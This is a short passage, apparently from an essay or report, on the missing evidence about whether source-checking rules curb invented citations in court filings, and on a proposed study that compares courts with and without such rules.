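No comparable evidence yet shows whether checking rules work. Court cases declined in 2026 as judges became stricter, but the models were also improving. The large audit of references stops in August 2025, too early to show any effect of arXiv's ban. People can also easily sign a statement that they checked their sources without having done so. A court could make this harder by requiring lawyers to submit a copy of each passage they rely on, which a clerk or an opponent could compare with the argument in minutes.

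Courts will adopt such rules at different times, so researchers could measure the rules' effect by comparing courts. They could take random samples of filings, look up every citation, and compare how the rate of invented citations changed in courts that introduced a checking rule and in courts that had not, over the same months. Unlike a count of published decisions, this would include invented cases that nobody had noticed.
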